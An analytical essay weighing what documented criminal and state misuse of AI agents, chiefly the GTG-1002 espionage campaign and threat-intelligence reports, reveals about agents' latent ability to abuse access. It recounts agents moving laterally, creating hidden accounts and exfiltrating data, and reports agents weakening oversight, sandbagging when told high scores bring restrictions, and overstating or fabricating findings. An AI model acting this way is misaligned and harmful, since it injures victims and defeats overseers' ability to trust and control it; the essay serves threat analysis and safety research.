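# Criminal and state misuse of AI agents as evidence of what agents could do on their own

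## Why crimes committed with AI agents bear on what agents could do unasked

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to pursue a goal over many steps. Since 2025, AI developers and security firms have published accounts of criminals and state hackers using agents for break-ins, data theft and fraud. These accounts are mainly meant to help defenders, but they are also evidence about what the far larger number of agents doing honest work could do if they set out to abuse the access their users have given them.

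AI agents have considerable access. Codex, which OpenAI first built for programmers, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, about a fifth of them knowledge workers, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). By the end of September, Codex and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million, according to a Chinese news item, 三易生活's *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (2026). OpenAI's latest launches included agents that can "take on ongoing responsibilities", according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). An agent that repairs a company's software can read the source code and often holds the passwords and keys the software uses to reach customer data.

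Serious abuse of this access appears to be rare. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding-agent runs by its own staff over five months, and no real conversation set off the most severe alarm. Lesser misconduct is easier to find. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real transcripts, found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset.

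The obvious reading is that most agents mean well. The trouble is that an agent which could not have pulled off a theft would leave much the same record whatever its leanings. Nobody calls a toddler honest for failing to rob the bank where its mother works. (Not exactly the same record, granted. A toddler with designs on the vault might at least rattle the door, and an inept agent with bad intentions might leave a trail of botched attempts. So the lack of botched attempts counts for a little. It counts for less if the agent can tell that it would fail, and holds off for that reason.)

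### Ability and inclination

Whether an agent abuses its access depends partly on its ability, meaning what it can do with the tools and passwords it holds, and partly on its inclination to use that ability against the people it works for. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by a large international panel, likewise distinguish "capabilities" from "propensity" when they discuss AI systems slipping out of human control. They point out that capability alone is not enough, and they add a third factor, the setting, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the agent can reach, and what it has authority to do.

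Harm needs all of these at once, so a clean record could mean that any one of them was missing. This section distinguishes restraint, which means not abusing the access an agent holds, from latent exploitation ability, which is what the agent could do with that access if it tried to abuse it, whether or not it ever shows this ability. Anyone with the logs can observe restraint, but latent ability is hidden almost by definition.

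Directed misuse, meaning harmful use of an agent in which a human operator chooses the goal and orders the work, gives evidence of ability. The inclination comes from outside the model, so the outcome depends on ability and opportunity. Similarly, we learn little about whether locksmiths could burgle houses from the houses they leave alone, but a good deal from one locksmith hired by a gang. If the stolen data leaves the victim's network, the combination of human, software and model had the ability to take it, though the theft alone doesn't show which of them supplied that ability.

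A failed operation is much weaker evidence of what agents can do than a successful one. It may have failed because the target had good defences, because the operator was clumsy, or because the model refused to take part, as developers train their models to do. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the job.

In laboratory tests, too, the model attacks because a person tells it to. A researcher directs it at a practice network and measures how far it gets. Researchers can control the conditions in these tests, which they can't do in real cases, and there are far more tests than cases. But Bengio and colleagues give reasons not to rely on the tests too heavily. Most measure isolated skills rather than a whole attack. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest, then solved nothing in a professional one. Models have also become better at telling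 a test from real use, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. Unlike a test puzzle, a real company's network may offer no way in, and people there may notice the intruder.

### Agents, harnesses and permissions

*The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, contrasts chatbots, which answer questions, with agents, which take on delegated tasks of many steps. An agent uses external tools, inspects files, runs commands, and creates or changes things.

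The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. The harness, often called scaffolding, turns that text into action. It is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and links its steps together. In a typical loop, the harness passes the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model replies with a request, such as to open a file. The harness opens the file and returns the contents, and the model then requests its next step. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. A harness can also include approval points, where the agent waits for a human decision.

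How much harm an agent could do depends on what the harness connects it to. Bengio and colleagues distinguish access, the channels through which a system can affect the world, from permissions, its authorisation to take particular actions. The two often don't match. A credential is a password, key or session token that a system accepts as proof of identity, and it works for whoever presents it. If a company tells its agent only to read a database but gives it a key that also allows copying and deletion, the agent could copy or delete the whole database despite the instruction.

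Hackers had automated tools long before AI agents. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes the older tools as broadly determinate, in that someone could list in advance everything a tool might do, and a trained person had to aim it and interpret the output. An agent chooses its actions as it goes and adapts when one fails. Unlike a crime committed with a conventional scanner, a crime committed with an agent therefore raises the question of whose ability it displays and whether the agent could have done it alone.

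### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists divide an intrusion into stages, and a burglary at an office block gives a fair picture of them. Reconnaissance is finding out what systems a target has and where they may be weak, like walking round the building to see which windows don't shut. Then comes getting in, through the bad window or, very often, with a stolen key, which on a network means a stolen credential. Lateral movement is going from one compromised system to others in the same network: the burglar who got into the post room searches the desks there for keys to the finance office. Exfiltration is copying data out of the victim's systems. Here the picture strains a little, because the originals stay in the filing cabinet and the owner may not notice for months. Last, a criminal has to make money from the haul, by selling it or by charging the victim for silence. (Spies skip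 this part.)

In the summer of 2025, one operator used an agent at every stage of an extortion operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the case under the label GTG-2002; a GTG number is the company's tag for a group or person it has found misusing its Claude models. The agent was Claude Code, which Anthropic sells to ordinary programmers. Its work ranged from searching for weak points to analysing the victims' finances to help set the ransom.

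An agent legitimately deployed in a company already has access to its systems, so skill at outside reconnaissance and breaking in is weak evidence of what it could do unasked. Skill at lateral movement and exfiltration matters much more, as does the ability to do both unnoticed. The ability to make money probably matters least, since turning stolen data into cash tends to require bank accounts and accomplices, and an agent acting unasked might have some other goal. A case in which the operator supplied a working credential and the agent did the rest may therefore be more informative than a more dramatic one in which the agent broke through a strong defence.

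### From crimes under orders to restraint without them

Getting from the crimes to the honest agents takes several steps:

1. Agents carried out acts of intrusion, theft and fraud against real systems.
2. The ability to do so was largely the model's, and not the human's or the harness's.
3. That ability would be there without orders.
4. The agents whose restraint people observe have it too.
5. So their restraint tells us something about their inclinations.

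The first premise is factual, and good evidence for it would be what investigators want in any crime, such as the developer's logs of what the agent requested and what came back, confirmation from the victim, and matching traces found by an outside firm. An operator's boasts are weak evidence, and so is an agent's account of its own success without other support. The transcript study that found agents weakening oversight also found severe overselling, such as declaring unfinished tasks done, in 1.8% of sessions.

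It is harder to tell whose ability produced the result, because the human, the harness and the model all contributed and the result shows only what they achieved together. It would help to know who found the way forward when something went wrong, and whether the human at the approval points made real choices or simply approved everything. A novice who achieves what used to take a skilled team is better evidence of the model's ability than a veteran who does the same. Testing the same harness with a weaker model, or the same model with hardly any harness, would provide better evidence still. Comparisons across many operators also help, but they can support either interpretation. From 832 accounts that it had banned, Anthropic concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. This may mean that the model supplies the technical skill, but if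 humans did the orchestrating, the results still depended on their ability.

Threat analysts usually measure uplift, which is how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) breaks it down into speed, scale and depth. Uplift is easily confused with latent exploitation ability, which is what the agent could do without a human directing it. The two can differ widely, because an expert may gain a great deal from an agent that would fail without guidance. An elite team may also gain almost nothing from an agent that could have done the whole job alone, if the team could have done it without the agent.

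Most of the difficulty probably lies in the premise about orders. Besides a motive, orders may supply a plan, a list of targets, know-how, corrections after each mistake, and the operator's own servers and money. Without these, an agent bent on abuse would have to make its own plan and stick to it, presumably while also doing its assigned job under its owner's supervision. Operations in which someone typed a short goal and walked away would support the premise, as would experiments in which agents misuse their access without being told to. Long instruction files would count against it, and so would operations that stalled whenever the operator was away.

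The finding must also transfer to the agents people monitor. It transfers well if the criminals used the same commercial models and harnesses that companies use, and even better if honest users have since moved to stronger models. It transfers badly if the criminals had altered their model, if their victims had unusually poor security, or if ordinary agents have much narrower permissions than the criminals' agents gained. For example, a finding about an agent with an administrator's password may not apply to one that can only edit a spreadsheet.

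Even if all the premises hold, an agent's restraint is only some evidence of a good disposition. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a badly disposed agent would have been to act differently. An able agent might leave the customer database alone because it has no wish to take it, but also because it expects its owners to notice, because it is waiting for a better moment, or because nothing in its task brought the idea up. If one of the premises fails, the agents' good record can't settle whether they are well disposed, but that doesn't show that they are secretly hostile.

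### From advice to action, 2024 to 2026

Most of the evidence comes from threat-intelligence reports, which developers and security firms publish about malicious activity they have investigated. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team behind its reports looks for misuse of Claude, tries to identify who is responsible, bans the accounts and shares what it has learned.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024) describes five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that used its models to look things up, translate, debug and write simple code. The company judged that the models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for such work. By August 2025, Anthropic was describing models that performed attacks, "not just advising on how to carry them out". Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated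 cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group whose agents did most of the work while humans approved the main steps. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. In July, according to Happe and colleagues, JadePuffer became the first documented ransomware operation performed entirely by a language model. In September, Anthropic published a selection of the most notable and novel cases it had disrupted since December, which it warned were not typical misuse. In most of the cyber operations among them, AI had carried out or coordinated the attack itself, while humans set the targets and reviewed what it took.

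## What threat reports can and cannot show

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on computers they control, and most of what they know about crimes committed with those models starts with what passes through those computers. Each time a harness requests the model's next step, it sends the operator's instructions and the results of earlier steps. The developer can therefore read the prompts, the model's replies, each tool call (a request to run a tool) and much of what the tool returned. These records are the best evidence of whether the operator or the model did the work. If the operator typed nothing while an agent failed to log in to a server, looked for another password and got in with it, the developer's logs will show that.

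Developers have a much harder time finding out what happens outside the conversation. Operators can work by hand, use ordinary hacking software, switch to another company's model, or run a downloaded model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. If the user had edited those reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

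Companies that report misuse often cannot see the damage either. In one romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI wrote that it could not verify this. It had slightly more evidence about a gang posing as lawyers who recover lost money, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued public warnings. The warnings confirm that the fraud was real, but they do not show how much money the gang took.

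### Detection, attribution and selection

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers a year of misuse of Anthropic's models, reports that automated safeguards flag some suspicious accounts and human investigators find others. Some operators are easy to spot. A user in the Cambodian network asked ChatGPT for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operatives used the chatbot to write updates for their bosses. People caught this way are presumably more careless than those who avoid detection, and quite possibly less skilled.

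Investigators usually infer who the operator is from circumstantial clues. OpenAI judged that one set of accounts was probably run from mainland China because the users wrote in simplified Chinese characters and kept mainland office hours, while claiming to work for a Hong Kong firm. Anthropic linked the group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage partly because of the operator's language and choice of targets, and said this conclusion was consistent with earlier public reporting. The account holder may not be the operator, since some operators use access keys stolen from other customers.

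An operator's skill matters much more than which government they work for when judging what an agent could do on its own, but that skill has become harder to infer from an attack. Anthropic warns that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation, because AI can now supply it. A polished attack could come from an expert or from a novice with a good model, and an analyst needs the logs or independent knowledge of the operator to tell which.

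Few of the cases that investigators find are made public in any detail. Anthropic picks notable and novel ones for its case studies. Its larger statistical study excluded accounts with too little detail to classify, which probably removed some people who did little and some who hid their activity well.

### Evidence from victims and from attackers' servers

Investigators whom a victim calls in can see which machines the intruder entered, which files left the network and how long the attack took, so they can establish the damage much better than someone who sees only the prompts. They usually can't see the prompts themselves, so they have to infer the use of AI from the pace of the attack or from what the intruder left behind, such as code with the style and comments typical of a language model. A fast attack suggests AI, but conventional scripts are fast too. Malicious software that contacts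 a language model while it runs is better evidence.

Occasionally an operator leaves a server open to the internet, and researchers find scripts, stolen files and sometimes prompts on it. These finds can cover several victims and any model the operator used, including one that no developer monitors. But they depend on luck and come from operators who don't secure their machines.

The best-supported cases combine these kinds of evidence. Google is well placed to do this. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on data from Google's Gemini models, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business. Separate companies can also identify the same operation. Anthropic notes that Microsoft's threat-intelligence team had described, in July 2026, the method of theft through hotel Wi-Fi that GTG-20006 used. This supports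 Anthropic's account of what the attackers did to their victims, but the main evidence for how much of it an agent did is Anthropic's logs.

Threat reports can also be wrong. The AI Incident Database's *Cybersecurity firms* lists a complaint by the company MeetingTV, which alleges that a security firm's AI-assisted report wrongly linked MeetingTV's web domain to malicious Chinese infrastructure and got the company's domains blocked.

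### A year of banned accounts

Hand-picked cases can't show what is common among people who misuse agents. Guru and colleagues tried to find out by studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done with the model and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, which groups techniques under 14 tactics, such as lateral movement. They recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

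Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three components:

- the threat that the actor poses;
- the model's contribution to the harm that the actor asked for;
- the impact, whether observed or only potential.

The usual security formula for risk multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack needs all three to succeed, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they were asking which users deserve defenders' attention. To use invented numbers, someone who built working malicious software with Claude might score 30 for threat and 30 for the model's contribution, but 0 for impact because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while adding them gives 60. A beginner with no bad intent who accidentally produces a dangerous program would also score 0 by multiplication but above 0 by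 addition.

Because the score is a sum, a high-scoring account may never have broken into anything. The study's most prominent finding is that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Users were doing more worrying things with the model, but it doesn't follow that more of them were succeeding. Guru and colleagues also allow that better detection may have contributed to the rise. But they point to a change in what users were doing, which makes it less likely that detection explains the whole rise. Users turned somewhat less to building tools and to phishing, and more to finding accounts on a victim's network and copying data out automatically.

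Most of the 832 accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks. Sixty-nine percent had it develop tools, nearly always malicious software, and 65% had it disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observations. Exfiltration made up 2.8%. This limits what the sample can show about trusted agents, because lateral movement and exfiltration are the skills that matter most in an agent that already has access.

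The study counts what people used the model for, so a low count for lateral movement doesn't show that the models were bad at it. Users may never have got into a network, or they may have preferred to do that part by hand or with another tool. The 54 accounts that did use the model for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and this technique distinguished high-risk users better than any other. That may be partly because the scoring gives the most weight to techniques such as lateral movement.

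Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues took skill out of the risk score to avoid comparing it with itself, and its correlation with what remained was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques a user employed had a correlation of 0.27 with risk. Squaring these correlations shows that skill could account for about 8% of the variation and the number of techniques for about 7%. Whether someone used the chat window, the programming interface or Claude Code made no detectable difference to risk, and 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code.

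The low correlations fit the idea that models make up for missing skill, but they are weak evidence for it. They would be more convincing in a random sample of criminals. Every account here was bad enough to ban and documented well enough to analyse, and that kind of filtering can weaken a correlation. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor predictor of who scores most, because short players mostly had to be exceptional to get in. The score also measures how concerning a case is, not how much the model added to the actor's abilities.

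GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, had the account with the highest possible score, 100. It used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference in risk to the group's harness, which let Claude Code carry out one stage of an attack after another and decide what to do next. A list of techniques can't capture this. ATT&CK has an entry for moving between machines, but none for an agent that decides by itself to do so.

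### A count of published attacks

Anthropic's figures cover only its own models. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a tally kept by Daniel Miessler, who writes a newsletter on security and AI, covers all companies' models. By 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries going back to January 2023, all from published reports. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67, and assisted a human in the other 197. It ran at least part of the attack in none of the 27 entries from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 from 2026.

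Miessler grades the evidence for each entry. For the 146 "confirmed" entries, the model's developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that AI was used and has direct evidence, such as logs or recovered prompts. The 110 "strong" entries rest on a credible firm's inference from traces such as code that looks machine-written. For the other 33, which are "suspected", the evidence is thin, second-hand or only the attacker's word.

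The grade shows whether the attackers used AI, not whether the attack succeeded or whether the AI was as independent as the report claimed. A "confirmed" entry can still depend entirely on one company's account. Of the 289, 201 have only one independent publisher and 57 have two or more. The tally is therefore a good index of what firms have published, but it can't serve as an independent check on them.

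Its totals also depend on what counts as an incident. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 come from one OpenAI report, published that February, on five state-linked groups. Many of the early cases involve cloned voices and faked video calls but no agent. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, cautions that the site has certainly missed some attacks and got others wrong. The rise in AI-run attacks is steep enough that it is probably real, but some of it must come from more firms looking for such attacks and finding an audience for their reports.

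In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, by contrast, 329 of the 426 incidents listed under malicious actors are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker draws on reports that people voluntarily submit to the AI Incident Database, and MIT acknowledges that this introduces some sampling bias. Members of the public are more likely to notice a fake celebrity asking for money than an agent going through a company's servers.

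### Where the developers disagree

In October 2025, after OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) concluded that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining novel offensive capability from OpenAI's models. By contrast, Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-backed operations and individuals. It reported that a hacktivist, several profit-seeking criminals and a state spy had each run sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have needed a skilled team a year earlier.

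Eleven months of progress in AI explain some of this. They can't explain all of it, because Anthropic was already describing agents that carried out attacks in August 2025, before OpenAI's statement. A month after that statement, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a shift beyond productivity gains, to malicious software that used AI to change its behaviour while running. (By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was again writing of productivity gains, in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development, so not too much should hang on how a firm words its summary in a given quarter.)

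The companies were also looking at different products and different crimes. Four-fifths of the accounts in Anthropic's study had used Claude Code, which can run commands by itself. OpenAI's reports from 2026 mostly concern people who used ChatGPT to write and translate. The February report is about scams and influence campaigns, while *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August, are about propaganda. The newest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October, covers a Russian front organisation and a set of fake Iranian journalists. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the Russian front published was produced by local employees who apparently had no idea whom they were working for.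 Cases like these provide little evidence about whether an agent can get through a network.

Threat reports show even less about the limits of OpenAI's models. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), OpenAI has said its Astra model meets the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Anyone relying on OpenAI's threat reports from that year would have badly underestimated its models.

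Once differences in date, product and visibility are accounted for, OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as "novel". All 13,873 observations in Anthropic's study fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This is weaker evidence of old methods than it sounds, because the categories are broad and the study's method was to match activity to them. Anthropic considers faster and broader operations a greater risk than new exploits. So OpenAI could be right that the methods were old even if an agent was now carrying them out, as Anthropic says. Anthropic's point is the one that matters for latent exploitation ability, because an agent wouldn't need a new method to steal its employer's customer database.

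Some evidence also points to novelty in the stricter sense. Google has reported its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit (a way of using a flaw that has no fix yet) that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that. This is a single case, and Google inferred the AI's role.

By the autumn of 2026 Google and Anthropic were describing a similar trend. Google's September report appeared under the heading "From Prompting to Autonomy", and *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) summarised its message as that both criminals and states were automating more and operating at larger scale. In October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), written with Mandiant, gave advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX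 and similar agent frameworks, which are designed for authorised security testing. The latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from 16 November 2026, is titled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". This agreement is stronger evidence than another Anthropic report would be, because Google monitors its own models and its responders work inside victims' networks.

### Biases in both directions

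Firms that publish threat reports often have something to sell. Google's May report included an invitation to book a demonstration of its threat-intelligence service, and in September the company launched a Gemini model for trusted defenders. These firms also have policy interests. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many security firms signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a joint public appeal to strengthen digital defences worldwide. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, argues for putting advanced AI into defenders' hands while there is still time. OpenAI's June report exposed Chinese accounts that blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills, a debate in which OpenAI has a stake. These interests don't make the findings false, but all these firms benefit if readers conclude that AI attacks are formidable and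 that AI is needed to stop them.

A developer also has reasons to play a case down. Its product was used to do the damage, and its safeguards failed to prevent it for at least a while. It can reduce the embarrassment by stressing that it caught the operator, or that the operator could have done the same with other tools. It isn't obvious which motive is stronger, and this may well differ from case to case.

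Threat reports select the most notable cases. This does limited harm to the claim that agents can do a certain thing, because one well-documented success is enough to show it. But it prevents any sound estimate of how reliably they do it, because nobody publishes the number of failed attempts. Reliability matters for a trusted agent, since one that succeeded once in fifty tries and set off alarms in the rest would soon be caught. The most striking cases are also more likely to be ones that the operator, the agent or the investigator exaggerated, so a spectacular claim with only one source deserves more suspicion than a mundane one.

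The cases missing from threat reports mostly make the reports understate what agents can do. The reports omit operators who were never caught, who are probably more skilled than average. They also omit operators who ran open models on their own hardware, unless a victim or an exposed server revealed them. Bans ended some operations before anyone could learn how far the agent would have got. Companies that have been robbed may choose not to disclose it.

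The strongest models are also largely missing from threat reports. All the cyber cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos and credits this partly to their safeguards. Those safeguards keep criminals from showing what the stronger models can do, but the models may still be capable of cyberattacks, and honest customers are already giving such models access to their systems.

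## An espionage campaign in which humans approved the main steps

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which agents running on its Claude models did most of the hacking, while humans decided at a few points whether the agents should continue. The group responsible, GTG-1002, targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins, as many as four according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025), and said that the US government was not among those breached. Guru and colleagues later added that the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure systems in more than one country.

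Anthropic's account gives unusual detail about who did what, including how many minutes humans spent. That makes the campaign useful for working out what an agent can do with real access, but only if the account is accurate and the human contribution was as small as it appears, and security researchers have disputed both.

### What the operators built

Before any attack began, people had to build the harness, which connected Claude Code to standard, free, open-source programs for penetration testing, such as network scanners and password crackers. Companies pay for penetration tests, which are authorised break-ins, to find their own weaknesses. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the harness was the hardest part of the whole system and took a lot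 of human labour. Anthropic found very little custom malicious software. The operators had put their programming effort into making the existing tools work together.

The harness divided each attack into tasks, such as checking a credential or extracting data, and gave them to separate Claude agents. It also tracked each attack's progress, moved it from one stage to the next and collected the results. Anthropic's account is vaguest about how much of this planning and coordination Claude did. One passage describes Claude as the orchestrator that broke the attacks into tasks, and the next describes it as an "execution engine" inside a larger automated system that had its own logic for managing the stages. Claude may therefore have planned the attacks, or it may only have carried out the tasks it was given.

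### From a target's name to stolen files

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. Humans played the main role only in the first, when an operator entered a target and started the system. The operators also misled the model about the purpose of the work.

In the reconnaissance phase, the agents surveyed several targets at once and kept the work on each one separate. They listed the systems they could reach, studied how users logged in and looked for likely weak points. In one of the successful break-ins, they also mapped the victim's internal network and identified its databases and other valuable systems. They catalogued hundreds of services across other targets. This phase produced a set of findings for a human to read.

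The agents then looked for a way in. In Anthropic's example, an agent found a flaw in a target's systems, read up on how to exploit such flaws, wrote its own code to do so, tested the code and wrote a report. A human reviewed the report and approved the attack. The agent then used the code to get in and started looking around.

The fourth phase was lateral movement. The agents collected credentials from the systems they had entered and tested them on other systems to learn which ones each credential opened. They chose which systems to enter next based on what they had found, while humans reviewed the credentials and authorised access to especially sensitive systems. A company's own agent would start at about this phase.

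In the fifth phase the agents took data. In Anthropic's example, the agent logged in to a database with stolen credentials, worked out its structure, extracted account details and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It also created a hidden account so that the group could come back. Then it downloaded the results, sorted them by intelligence value and wrote a summary, which a human used to decide what to take.

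The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. The agents kept files on what they had discovered, what they had stolen and how each attack had progressed. Anthropic has some evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams, which could have used these files to continue the attacks.

Good records also let the agents resume an operation after a break, over several days, without a human having to reconstruct where things stood. This was partly because the operators had built the harness to preserve the state of each attack. But harnesses for legitimate work often let agents keep notes too, and when they do, the tendency of language models to lose track of long tasks on their own offers little protection.

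### Where the agents had to wait

The agents needed the operators' approval to exploit a flaw, to use stolen credentials to move through a network, and for the final decision on what data to take and keep. According to Anthropic's shorter summary of the case, the operators made perhaps four to six decisions in total per hacking campaign.

At least some of these approvals were real decisions. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that the operators told Claude whether to continue, and sometimes asked if it was sure about something that looked wrong. Asking an agent to check its work is a form of help. But Anthropic hasn't published how often the operators refused or corrected anything, rather than reading a summary and approving it.

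The agent also did a lot without human approval. In the database example, the only human action comes at the end, after the agent has created the hidden account without approval and downloaded the data. MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue entry for the campaign treats the downloaded data as gathered in one place before it left the victim's systems. If so, the human still controlled the exfiltration.

Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, listed the approval points among the campaign's limitations. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham said that the attack "fundamentally required a human operator" at these points. I think this fails to distinguish between two explanations. The agents may have needed a human because they would have chosen badly, or they may have stopped because the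 operators had set them up to wait for approval. Spies have good reasons to want to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry, however competent the agent is. If the software running an agent makes it stop, we can't tell from the stop what the agent would have done next.

There is one hint that the humans were needed, and it comes from Anthropic's evidence that they were Chinese. According to Klein, in CyberScoop, the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and apparently did nothing on a Chinese holiday that fell during the operation. Graham mentioned lunch breaks. Software doesn't need lunch. If the agents could have carried on alone, we might expect the attacks to have run through the night and over the holiday. (This is only a hint. The published accounts don't separate the operators' activity from the agents', and the group may simply have disliked leaving agents unattended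 in somebody else's network.)

### How much of the work was human

Anthropic reports that finding a flaw and breaking in took 1 to 4 hours of agent work and 2 to 10 minutes of human work, and that the database theft took 2 to 6 hours of agent work and 5 to 20 minutes of human work.

The human share is the human time divided by the total time. It ranges from 0.8%, if the shortest review went with the longest agent job (2 minutes against 4 hours, or 2/242), to 14%, if the longest review went with the shortest job (10 minutes against 1 hour, or 10/70). Both extremes are probably unusual, because a longer job presumably gives the human more to read. If short reviews went with short jobs and long reviews with long jobs, the share was 3% to 5%.

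| Stage | Agent time | Human time | Possible human share | Share if short goes with short and long with long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 0.8–14% | 3–4% |
| Extracting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1.4–14% | 4–5% |

According to the figures in the last column, each minute of human attention kept an agent working for 18 to 30 minutes, so one operator could in principle have supervised around 20 agents at once. Klein estimates a smaller saving, with Claude reducing the number of people the campaign needed from about ten to one.

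These shares show how far the operators could stretch their time, but they are weak evidence of who did the difficult parts. If I spend five minutes loading a dishwasher that then runs for two hours, my share of the time is 4%, but that doesn't show that the dishwasher could do the other work in the kitchen. The agents presumably spent some of their hours waiting for scanners to finish. The human minutes exclude time spent building the harness and choosing targets, and may exclude some of the time spent checking.

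Anthropic's best-known figure is its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of an attack, as opposed to choosing targets and authorising the main moves. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, and put the human part at 10 to 20 percent of total effort. Graham's written testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security describes the 80 to 90 percent as a share of the campaign's tasks, and says humans reviewed output and directed the models in the rest. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026) described the figure as a share of actions.

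The AI's share of the effort can differ from its share of the tasks or actions, and the last two depend on how finely the work is divided. If the AI runs a network scan, counting the scan as 50 steps instead of one raises the AI's share, even though the work is the same. None of these measures appears to include building the harness.

Even a perfect count of the humans' share of the work would not show what would have happened without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five decision points and that one bad decision ruins it. An agent that decides well 95% of the time on its own would get through all five in 77% of attacks, while one that decides well 70% of the time would do so in only 17%. The humans' share of the work is the same in both cases, but the operation depends on them much more in the second. We would need the success rate without humans to tell which case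 GTG-1002 was closer to, and I don't know of any such figure for this campaign.

The pace of the attack does establish something narrower. At the peak, the agents made thousands of requests, often several per second, so no human can have been typing each instruction. (Anthropic first published this as "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it a day later. That is an awkward mistake to make about a number that carries so much of the argument.)

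### False findings

Anthropic wrote that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that it would also claim to have gotten into an internal system when it hadn't. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time the agents had saved. Anthropic called the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

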